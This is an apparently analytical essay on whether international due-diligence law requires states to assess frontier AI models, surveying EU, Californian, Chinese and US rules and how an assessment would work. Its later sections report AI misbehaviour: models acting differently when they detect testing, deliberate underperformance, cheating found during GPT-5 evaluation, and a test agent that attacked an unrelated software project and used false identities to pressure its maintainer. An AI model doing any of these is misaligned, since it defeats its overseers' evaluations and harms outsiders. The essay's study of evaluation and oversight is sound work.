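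The articles are only a draft, however, and Coco and Dias think the Commission confined them to physical uses of territory for practical reasons. Other parts of international law require states to consider what other people might do. In *Corfu Channel*, the Court held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships about mines in its waters, without deciding who had laid them. Under the climate opinion, states are expected to consider the emissions from burning oil, even though customers abroad burn it. The closest precedent may be Article 7 of the Arms Trade Treaty, which requires a state to assess, before it authorises an arms export, whether the buyer might use the weapons to violate international law. The treaty binds only its parties, which include China but not the United States.

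The comparison with oil is imperfect because a government can be almost certain that oil will be burned, whereas very few of a model's users will ever try to make a pathogen. The risk also depends on how much the model adds. Releasing a model that only repeats what is in a university library makes little difference, but if the model can guide an amateur past the mistakes that would normally stop him, the developer's state has good reason to foresee harm. Someone has to test the model to find out which is true, so the objection is stronger against holding the state responsible for a stranger's crime than against requiring it to assess the model.

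It is also unclear which state would owe the duty. Tran gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American firm's open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the company that deployed it is the obvious one to hold liable, but the American firm's liability is unsettled. The same is true of their governments. The state of origin is usually defined as the one in whose territory, or under whose jurisdiction or control, the activity takes place. Several states could meet that definition, because the model may be trained in one, hosted on servers in another and offered by a business in a third. Only the state where the developer trains the model can require a test before anyone else has it.

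### Does anyone know how likely the harm is?

The third premise is that some AI models carry a risk of significant harm. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of the researchers who answered thought AI could lead to a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. They add that these respondents put the odds of extinction at 10 per cent or more, but the footnote for that figure also cites a second survey. These surveys show that experts are worried, but a court could learn little from them about any particular model.

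Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that most of the experts who warn of extinction claim only that nobody can rule it out, not that it is likely. But the duty also covers unlikely disasters, and a state may not ignore plausible indications of danger, even if a government objects that no court should impose duties on the basis of a guess.

The risk of an epidemic or a poisoned river would be enough to justify assessment, even without a risk of extinction. In May 2025, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or similar weapons. A developer's doubt about its own product is more specific than a survey, and it seems a fair example of a plausible indication.

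Governments' public statements have also made it harder for them to argue in court that they knew of no risk to investigate. According to Druzin and colleagues, for example, the British deputy prime minister told the UN General Assembly in September 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

Coco and Dias write that, for dangerous applications such as autonomous weapons or AI in nuclear power stations, even "the slightest chance" of a malfunction calls for the utmost care. That standard would be far too broad for all AI, since any program can fail. The International Law Commission's definition of risk leaves out remote chances of lesser harm, so it would exclude most AI models in use, as well as small cross-border wrongs. Tran mentions an Australian mayor who considered suing the American company OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal.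 He had a real grievance, but that kind of harm does not oblige a state to carry out an assessment.

### Private developers

International law places this duty on states, but in principle the duty can cover the activities of private companies, which build most of the leading models. Private companies also owned the Orion mill and the smelter at Trail, and in both cases the state had to supervise them.

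Botnia needed a permit, which gave Uruguay an obvious opportunity to demand a study. But a government may have no such opportunity with an AI model if its law lets companies release models without permission. That gap probably doesn't excuse the state, because due diligence includes amending inadequate laws, and the Commission's 2001 articles require prior authorisation for risky activities.

Oyarzábal warned that nobody has yet drawn a clear line between the due diligence that states owe and the due diligence expected of companies, and he was not certain that anyone could. The line matters for AI because a developer may test its models thoroughly on its own initiative, and its government may then say that an assessment exists. But a state authority still has to evaluate the company's work, so a government that never reads the developer's report has not carried out an assessment.

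### The International Law Commission's current work

Most of these questions depend on whether due diligence has a general form outside particular fields such as environmental law. The International Law Commission took up the subject in May 2025 and appointed Ridings, a New Zealand barrister, as special rapporteur. In her first report (A/CN.4/792, 4 March 2026), she reviews material on due diligence since the late nineteenth century. UNIDIR notes that she acknowledges the uncertainty about the legal character of due diligence. She proposes to look for elements common to international law in general and to its special fields, possibly including cyberspace.

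In the Commission's debate on the report, Oyarzábal agreed on 6 July that it was too early to decide whether due diligence is an obligation in its own right. He recalled that several states had argued in the climate proceedings for a broad version of due diligence, which would cover more than environmental harm and would not require the harm to be significant. If the Commission agreed with them, he said, it would have to explain how their view fitted with its 2001 articles.

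He was also wary of using environmental law as the template, even though it has the most developed procedures. Some of its elements may be too specific to the field to use elsewhere, and he feared that general rules drawn from it might work "only through distortion". He noted that the International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, had given up its own study of due diligence because it lacked a workable method across fields. His warning applies to AI. A requirement to examine a risk before creating it could probably be extended to AI models, but rules about sampling a river could not.

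Members discussed a general duty but did not settle whether one exists. Neither Oyarzábal's statement nor the due diligence entry in the International Law Commission's official summary, *Seventy-seventh Session (2026)*, mentions AI. The fields Oyarzábal lists from Ridings's survey are environmental law, human rights, humanitarian law and cyberspace. The summary records that the Commission considered the due diligence report but mentions no draft rules on the subject, although the first report on piracy that year came with 18 draft articles.

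The International Law Commission adopted its annual report on 30 July and published the final version on 14 September. Chapter XI covers due diligence. Governments could respond in the Sixth Committee, the UN General Assembly's legal committee, which held four meetings on the Commission's work between 26 and 28 October (Sixth Committee, *Report of the International Law Commission*, 2026).

On the *International Law Commission* page of her website, Ridings says that states and international organisations have been asked for examples of practice for her second report. Their answers could matter more for AI than the debate so far. If a government said it tests AI models partly because it owes this to other countries, that would be evidence of opinio juris, which the argument for a customary duty badly lacks.

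### Could anyone sue the United States or China?

Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, and neither country accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction. The United States accepted it in 1946 but withdrew in 1986, after the Court agreed to hear Nicaragua's case over American support for rebels there. The People's Republic of China has never accepted it. Either country could agree to let the Court hear a particular case, but a government accused of failing to supervise its AI companies would have little reason to.

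The United States and China both belong to some treaties that allow states to bring disputes to an international court or tribunal. Several old American commercial treaties still refer disputes about their own terms to the ICJ, but a claim about an untested AI model would be hard to fit into one. China is more open to claims about the sea because, unlike the United States, it is a party to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The Philippines brought China to arbitration under that convention without needing its further consent. In theory, a neighbour could do the same if an AI model made under China's jurisdiction threatened serious marine pollution and China had not assessed the risk.

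A claim against some other host states would be easier to bring. The United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, accepts the ICJ's jurisdiction with exceptions, so another state that has also accepted it might be able to sue. The United Kingdom and France are also parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows individuals to take a government to the European Court after trying the national courts. The claim most likely to reach an international judge may therefore be a right-to-life claim against a European government, and it would not directly affect models made in California or Hangzhou.

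## Do states already require AI models to be assessed?

By the time of *Pulp Mills*, almost every state required EIA in its own law. A customary duty to assess AI models would need a comparable practice that states followed out of a sense of legal obligation. About 30 states now require developers to assess some of their AI models, but nearly all of these rules have applied for less than two years, and no government appears to have adopted them because it believed it had a legal duty to other countries to do so.

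### The binding rules

The most detailed rule is Article 55 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. According to *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk.

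Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level" and report serious incidents (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*). These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

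Much of the detail is in a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must always assess four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over the model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market, and keep monitoring the risks afterwards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. Meta refused to sign, but it still has to comply with Article 55.

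In the United States, only individual states have binding rules. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026, although some provisions start a year later, according to the National Law Review. It applies to models whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

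These developers have to address "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Information already publicly available in much the same form does not count, so a model that only repeats a chemistry textbook is outside the definition.

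SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework for assessing these risks and to follow it, but does not prescribe any particular test. By the time it releases a model, the developer must also publish summaries of its assessments and their results. *Pulp Mills* also left the content of an assessment open, but for a state to decide rather than a company. SB 53 falls short of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles because no official has to evaluate the assessment before the release.

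A "substantially modified" model needs a new report. This partly answers the question of when a change requires a fresh assessment, which came up with the Orion mill, but the developer decides which modifications are substantial.

New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025 and then amended it to follow California's law closely. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

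China's main rule is older and has a different purpose. Under its 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI, a company must carry out a security assessment if it offers the Chinese public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The company must also register with the regulator, in practice before launch. The assessment covers the training data and the model's answers, and mostly concerns content that Chinese law prohibits. Under a 2024 technical document on how to carry out the assessment, the company should have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions.

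South Korea joined this group in January 2026, when its AI Basic Act came into force. Developers of the largest models (the threshold is 10²⁶ operations) must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life.

| | EU, Article 55 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | China, Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Models above 10²⁶ operations; main duties on developers with revenue over $500 million | Much the same as California | Public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people; no computing threshold |
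| Subject of the assessment | Systemic risks at Union level | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk, defined much as in California | Training data and output, mostly for prohibited content |
| Timing | Under the code, a report before the model goes on the market | Summaries before or at release | Summaries before or at release | In practice, before public launch |
| After release | Continuing risk assessment; reports of serious incidents | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; new report after substantial modification | Incident reports within 72 hours | Provider must correct illegal content and report it |
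| Who sees the results | The AI Office, in confidence; under the code, sometimes a public summary | The public sees summaries; the state's emergency office receives incident reports and summaries on internal use, in confidence | The public sees summaries; the new state office receives incident reports | The regulator |
| Does harm abroad count? | Only through its effect on the EU | Yes, the definition has no territorial limit | Yes, the definition has no territorial limit | No, and services offered only abroad are outside the rules |

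The last row matters most for customary law. In the river cases, the state of origin had to study the harm its project might do to foreigners. Article 55 does almost the opposite. It requires an American company that sells a model in France to consider the risk to Europeans, but it does not require a French company to consider the risk to Brazilians. The Chinese rules are even more domestic, because they do not apply to a developer in Hangzhou that offers its model only to foreigners.

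The California and New York laws come closest to the Court's approach because they count deaths in other countries the same as deaths in the United States, but neither law requires anyone to warn those countries.

### Voluntary testing in Washington

Federal policy has changed direction more than once. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the order. In June 2026 Trump signed his own order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes it as the first time his administration has directly engaged with evaluating frontier models before deployment.

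Under the order, the head of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities. A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

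On 29 September, six companies signed a White House accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord gave no dates. The companies have since agreed to form internal teams to monitor model safety and to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). These pledges are voluntary too, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

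The government may be stricter in practice than these documents suggest. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a Senate bill that would require approval before release as "in effect formalizing" the administration's current approach. But informal pressure and a classified benchmark are weak evidence of custom because, in the International Law Commission's account, practice has to be known to other states before it can contribute to a customary rule.

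The administration has also tried to override state AI laws. A December 2025 order directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge them, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Justice Department then intervened in a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, the law firm Pillsbury notes. Colorado replaced that law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that a federal regulatory scheme overrides such laws where they conflict. None of these measures is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the agency can displace state law.

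Congress could override state AI laws, but has become less willing to. A House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have overridden them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's revised version, published in November, would let state laws stand if they protect people better than the federal bill.

By early December, Congress had passed none of the three serious proposals before it: Trahan's FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE draft would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before they are used, even internally, although most of its measures would take effect only after 18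 months. Passing any of the three would give the United States, which has the most leading developers, a binding federal rule.

### Promises and resolutions

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to assess the risks of their frontier models before deploying them and throughout their lifecycle. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. These promises are broader than the requirements in SB 53, but the conduct of companies does not count as state practice.

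Testing by government institutes does count as state practice. In 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release, which shows that a government can examine a frontier model in advance. But the developers had agreed to the tests, so the tests are weak evidence that either government thought it had a duty to conduct them.

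Governments have also made joint statements about testing AI. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that frontier developers have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing and evaluation. In March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, without a vote, that encouraged states to promote the testing and evaluation of AI systems before deployment. The Assembly later created a scientific panel to summarise research on AI's risks and benefits, but the panel does not test models. None of these texts describes assessment as a legal obligation.

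### Is this enough for custom?

A customary rule needs a general practice among states, and their practice of assessing AI is much less general than their practice of EIA was in 2010. The first EIA statute was 40 years old by then. In 2012 the geographer Richard Morgan counted 191 of the UN's 193 members that either had a national EIA law or had signed an international legal instrument referring to EIA. For AI, the count is 29 states, made up of the 27 EU members, China and South Korea.

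Morgan's count is generous because it includes countries that had signed a treaty but never passed a law. A similarly loose measure would also raise the count for AI assessment, since no government opposed the 2024 UN resolution. But signing a treaty is a stronger commitment than letting a resolution pass.

Someone defending a customary duty could reasonably reply that only a few countries have companies able to train frontier models, so their practice matters more than the number of laws. That makes the United States and China the most important cases. California's law counts as American practice, since international law treats the organs of a federal state's component units as organs of the state. However, the Commission's conclusions allow a court to give less weight to a country's practice if it varies, and the US federal government has spent a year trying to override state AI laws. China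 does require assessments, but mainly of what a chatbot may say to Chinese users.

The rest converge in some respects. The EU, California, New York and South Korea all single out very large models by the computing power used to train them, and all expect the developer to examine severe risks. The European and Californian rules both cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Their computing thresholds differ by a factor of ten, and a Californian developer can publish its summaries on the day of release. These differences would not rule out a customary duty, because EIA laws also vary a great deal and the Court left their details open. China diverges more seriously because its rules deal largely with a different danger.

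The other requirement, opinio juris, is almost entirely missing. The governments' stated reasons for these measures are domestic. The EU Act's stated purpose begins with improving "the functioning of the internal market", and Trump's order refers to "an America First cybersecurity effort". The California legislature's 16 findings in SB 53 mention public trust, competition and public safety, but no obligation to other countries. According to one finding, safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. This resembles the language of due diligence, but it concerns companies and does not refer to international law.

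The Court did not examine opinio juris closely in *Pulp Mills*, and a future court might not do so for AI. But Uruguay had conceded the duty in that case, and no government has yet made a comparable concession about AI. On the present evidence, a court could not accurately say that the practice of assessing AI models "has gained so much acceptance among States".

### What the rules could still prove

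These laws could matter in court even if they never become custom. If a state already has a duty to prevent harm, judges have to decide whether it took enough care, and they can compare its conduct with what other governments require. In its 2025 climate opinion, the Court accepted that the "current standards" for due diligence may come from binding or non-binding norms.

Suppose a model helps a criminal shut down hospitals in a neighbouring country, and the state where the developer trained it had never required any test. A court would first have to accept that the duty of prevention covers this kind of harm. The neighbour could then point to Article 55, the European code and SB 53 and ask why the state had done nothing similar, without having to show that any of these rules bound that state.

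The state would struggle to argue that assessing such models was impractical, because several of the leading developers already assess their models for the European market. It would also struggle to argue that it lacked the money, because a country with a company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model can probably afford a few evaluators.

The comparison has limits. In the United Nations text of the climate opinion, paragraph 287 opens a passage headed "Relevant international rules and standards". The opinion's opening summary also refers to decisions of Conferences of the Parties, the meetings of governments that have joined the climate treaties. AI has no equivalent body, and a California statute is not an international standard. The 2024 UN resolution is international but too vague to show what a particular test should have included. The Council of Europe's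 AI convention, whose Article 16 requires risk and impact assessment, is closer to what the Court had in mind.

National laws could still help show how "a good Government", in the International Law Commission's phrase, would act. They could also count against the states that passed them, as China's EIA law did in the South China Sea case. If a Californian developer ignored its own framework and nobody enforced SB 53, a foreign government could cite that law against the United States. The United States might reply that the law was too onerous. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect California's choices in implementing SB 53 to affect AI governance around the world, and disputes like this may be one way that happens. Holding states to their own laws also creates a bad incentive, because a court has less to hold a government to if it has passed no AI law.

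A government also cannot simply rely on another country's assessment. Information that authorities obtain under Article 55 is confidential, so US officials may have no access to the report that an American developer sends to the EU. To find out whether the developer's model is dangerous, they have to ask the developer or test the model themselves.

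## What would an assessment of an AI model have to include?

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model in one country and plans to sell access to it worldwide, and a court has accepted that the duty of prevention extends to such a model. The company's government, as the state of origin, would then have to follow the Court's sequence. It would screen the model, ensure that someone assesses it if the risk is significant, notify and consult other states if the assessment confirms the risk, and keep monitoring. No court has applied these steps to an AI model, so this is an analogy, and some steps fit AI models much better than others.

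### Screening the model

In the road case, the Court looked at the scale of the project, its location and the sensitivity of its surroundings. Each factor has a rough counterpart for an AI model.

| Factor | Costa Rica's road | The AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Length, and how much of it was new | Computing power used in training, and what the model can do |
| Location | Distance from the river | Reach: who can use the model, where and with which tools |
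| Surroundings | Protected wetlands nearby | Exposure: for example, hospitals that run outdated software |

Scale is the easiest to measure because the company chooses how much computing power to use. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for every parameter and every token. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up the model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from.) If the model has 500 billion parameters and trains on 40 trillion tokens, the total is:

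6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

A training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations is 12 times the EU's threshold and slightly above California's. If each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 35,000 chips would need about 99 days. The company's plans include these numbers before training starts, so an official could calculate the total in advance, just as someone could have measured Costa Rica's road along the San Juan River on a map in 2010.

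If the company uses only 30 trillion tokens, the total falls to 9 × 10²⁵ operations, below California's threshold, though the model would probably be almost as capable. If the company later uses another 2 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning, the model is above the threshold again. A computing threshold is a good way to pick out models that need a closer look, but falling below it is weak evidence that a model is safe. A smaller model could be more dangerous than a larger one if its training concentrated on virology or hacking.

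The EU's law allows for this in an annex, which lists other things to consider, such as the quality of the training data, benchmark results and how autonomously the model can work (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). The annex also covers reach, presuming a large market impact once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Kierans and colleagues find it unclear what would lead the Commission to designate a model, apart from its number of users and its size. The road judgment has a similar problem, since it listed factors without weights.

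Unlike a road, an AI model has no fixed location, and its developer decides how far it reaches. The developer can refuse to serve some countries, check who its customers are or withhold risky tools. The result of screening therefore depends partly on the release plan, and a developer that changes its plan should expect its model to be screened again.

Exposure is the hardest factor to judge. The Ramsar Convention has a public list of protected wetlands, but nobody publishes a list of the hospitals with the weakest computer security, because it would help attackers. Officials in the state of origin also can't inspect foreign hospitals. Costa Rica had a similar problem when it needed to sample a river that belonged to Nicaragua. In both cases, the practical answer is to ask the other government early.

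This model would fairly clearly need a full assessment. It would be very large and available everywhere, and in 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that a much less capable model would help people make weapons. The company cannot test the model before it exists, but it can extrapolate from its previous one. The state should therefore screen the model before training, using computing power and forecasts, and again afterwards, using test results.

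### When does the activity start?

The Court required Costa Rica to assess its road before construction, and rejected the later studies. An AI model has no single equivalent to the start of construction. The activity could start with training, use inside the company, release to customers, or publication of the weights, which are the parameter values after training.

There is a case for assessing a model before it is trained. Kierans and colleagues argue that the risks emerge during development, because a model might escape control or be stolen. An assessment this early can cover only forecasts, the company's security and its plan for testing partly trained versions, but it is still worth having because no later assessment could lead the company to train a different model.

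Internal use is easier to overlook. Companies may use their strongest models in-house for long periods, partly to help build the next ones, and Kierans and colleagues point out that outside regulators cannot see this. Outsiders have begun to study it. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the nonprofit evaluator METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. (An agent is a model connected to software that lets it carry out tasks.) If thousands of employees have been using a model for three months before launch, an assessment published on launch day comes too late for the risks of those months, just as Costa Rica's 2013 study came too late for the stretches of road already finished.

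Anthropic has introduced a 14-day wait before its staff can use a newly trained frontier model for research, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Two weeks is enough for a first round of tests, but hardly enough for a full assessment and a consultation with foreign governments.

Most existing rules cover the release stage. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the US government's request, to allow time for capability assessments. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. This sequence comes close to the Court's rule in practice. An assessment at this stage can still change the safeguards and affect who gets access, but it cannot undo anything that happened during training or internal use.

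A company cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them. Anyone can copy the model, run it on their own computers and train it further to remove its safeguards. If a study done after release finds a danger, the company can do little except warn people, whereas it could switch off a model that runs only on its own servers. The rule against after-the-fact studies therefore applies most strongly to published weights. The assessment should assume that someone will remove the safeguards, and should allow for better tools that people may attach to the model in later years.

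A court could treat each of these four moments as a new step that needs its own assessment beforehand, like the later works on Costa Rica's road. A company that had tested its model before selling access would then have to assess it again before publishing the weights.

### Why a test can miss what a model can do

A low score on a dangerous task is reassuring only if the testers tried hard enough. Suppose each attempt by the model has an independent one in 100 chance of success. A tester who tries ten times has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no successes. A criminal who tries 200 times has an 87 per cent chance of at least one. The tester would need about 300 failures in a row to rule out a success rate of one in 100 with 95 per cent confidence. Repeated attempts matter most for hacking, where it is usually obvious when one has worked. They matter less for making a toxin, because someone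 with 200 different recipes might not know which one was right.

The software around a model, known as its *harness*, also affects the result. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that a weaker model with a better harness could outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A tester who types questions into a chat window may therefore learn little about what the same model can do with a web browser, a place to run code and a day to work, but testing the complete system costs much more.

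Unlike a river, a model can also behave differently when there are signs that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI that demonstrated this effect. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. One of its concerns was that the model's awareness of being tested could have weakened the tests of its behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran into the same difficulty in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). In a replayed scenario, newer Claude models attacked outsiders less often than an older one, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much safer they had become.

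Another limit is that tests can become too easy. Once a model solves nearly every task, its score shows only a minimum level of ability. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had reached this point by August 2026. In November, METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also found that the relevant abilities were getting harder to measure.

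Most of these errors make a model look safer than it is. The numerical predictions in Australian impact statements were often wrong too, but the consultants were measuring something that, unlike a model, did not react to being assessed.

### What a careful assessment would contain

The best public example from 2025 is METR's evaluation of GPT-5 before its release. An AI system read GPT-5's written reasoning, and this review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). The checklist depends on the company's honesty, but it puts the company's answers on record. METR warned that extending this approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

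UNEP's and Espoo's lists of contents, which were written for mills and dams, adapt surprisingly well. For the hypothetical model, a careful assessment would include:

- the intended uses and the foreseeable misuses, including those in other countries
- tests of dangerous abilities by people who know the subject, with strong prompts, good tools and enough attempts to catch rare successes
- tests of the model with its safeguards removed, as well as of the version on sale
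- checks for deliberate underperformance and for signs that the model had recognised the tests
- alternatives, such as a later release, fewer customers or keeping the weights private
- the methods, assumptions and gaps in knowledge, in enough detail for someone else to repeat the work
- a plan for monitoring

The first item is easy to get wrong, because whoever chooses the subjects can leave out a whole danger. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report did not include cyberattacks among its core threats. Yet according to Hiscott and colleagues, the US government had asked Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models because of their cyber capabilities. Anthropic may have covered cyberattacks elsewhere, but a neighbouring state would want them covered in the assessment.

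Customary law probably doesn't require everything on this list. But a government would struggle to show due diligence if it relied on people who had tested the model only ten times, without tools, and reported that it was harmless.

### Tests that reach outsiders

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking ability of an AI model that had internet access. The model attacked a real software project unrelated to the test and created false identities to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) lists this among three major incidents that year in which agents got out of their test environments.

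A test of an AI agent can create the danger it is meant to detect, so the test itself needs screening before it starts. Environmental studies rarely have this problem, since taking water samples does not pollute the river. The need for screening is stronger when a government institute runs the test, because the institute's conduct is the conduct of the state.

Cutting the test off from the internet is the obvious precaution, but it makes the test less realistic and possibly easier for the model to recognise as a test. A sensible compromise would be to use a detailed copy of the relevant websites, whose owners have agreed to take part, with a person watching who can stop the run. A test on the open internet would then need a much stronger justification.

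### Who checks the company's work?

A state authority should evaluate the company's assessment, but no government yet does this thoroughly for frontier models. The closest equivalents are private arrangements between AI companies and outside evaluators, most of them only weeks old.

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best evidence of what an outside reviewer adds to an assessment. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk that its models would automate research. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but found that the report's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its own staff, and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone, but that it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests.

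The November review found a more serious problem with Anthropic's August report. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

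In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, so the public report had understated the acceleration. Five days after the review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

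Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks for this review and a companion study. METR held about fifteen interviews and looked at internal data, but did not try the unreleased models itself. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising. The benchmark part of the estimate was 1.9 times, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions, and it was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. The evidence that improvement has sped up is therefore much stronger than the evidence that its pace has doubled.

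METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models, which makes it more independent than most environmental consultants.

The weakness is that key evidence may not be published. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative because it could help other developers go faster. That is a respectable reason, and arguably about safety as well as commercial interest. But it leaves readers having to trust METR "much more than would be ideal", as METR says in a 2026 remark quoted by Brinsa.

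A state authority should be able to see more than those readers can. It could rely on METR as it would on any expert consultant, as long as its officials could read the evidence that was redacted and ask for more. These arrangements don't give them that right. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

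### The new embedded assessors

The terms are changing quickly. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

Anthropic had announced better terms for future work five days before that review appeared. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" for a team from METR, and states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. According to EconoTimes, six METR employees now have desks, company equipment and much the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic gave up its veto, but it can still require redactions within categories it set in advance, and it decides what falls within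 them.

OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviors such as deception. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them during training, testing and internal use.

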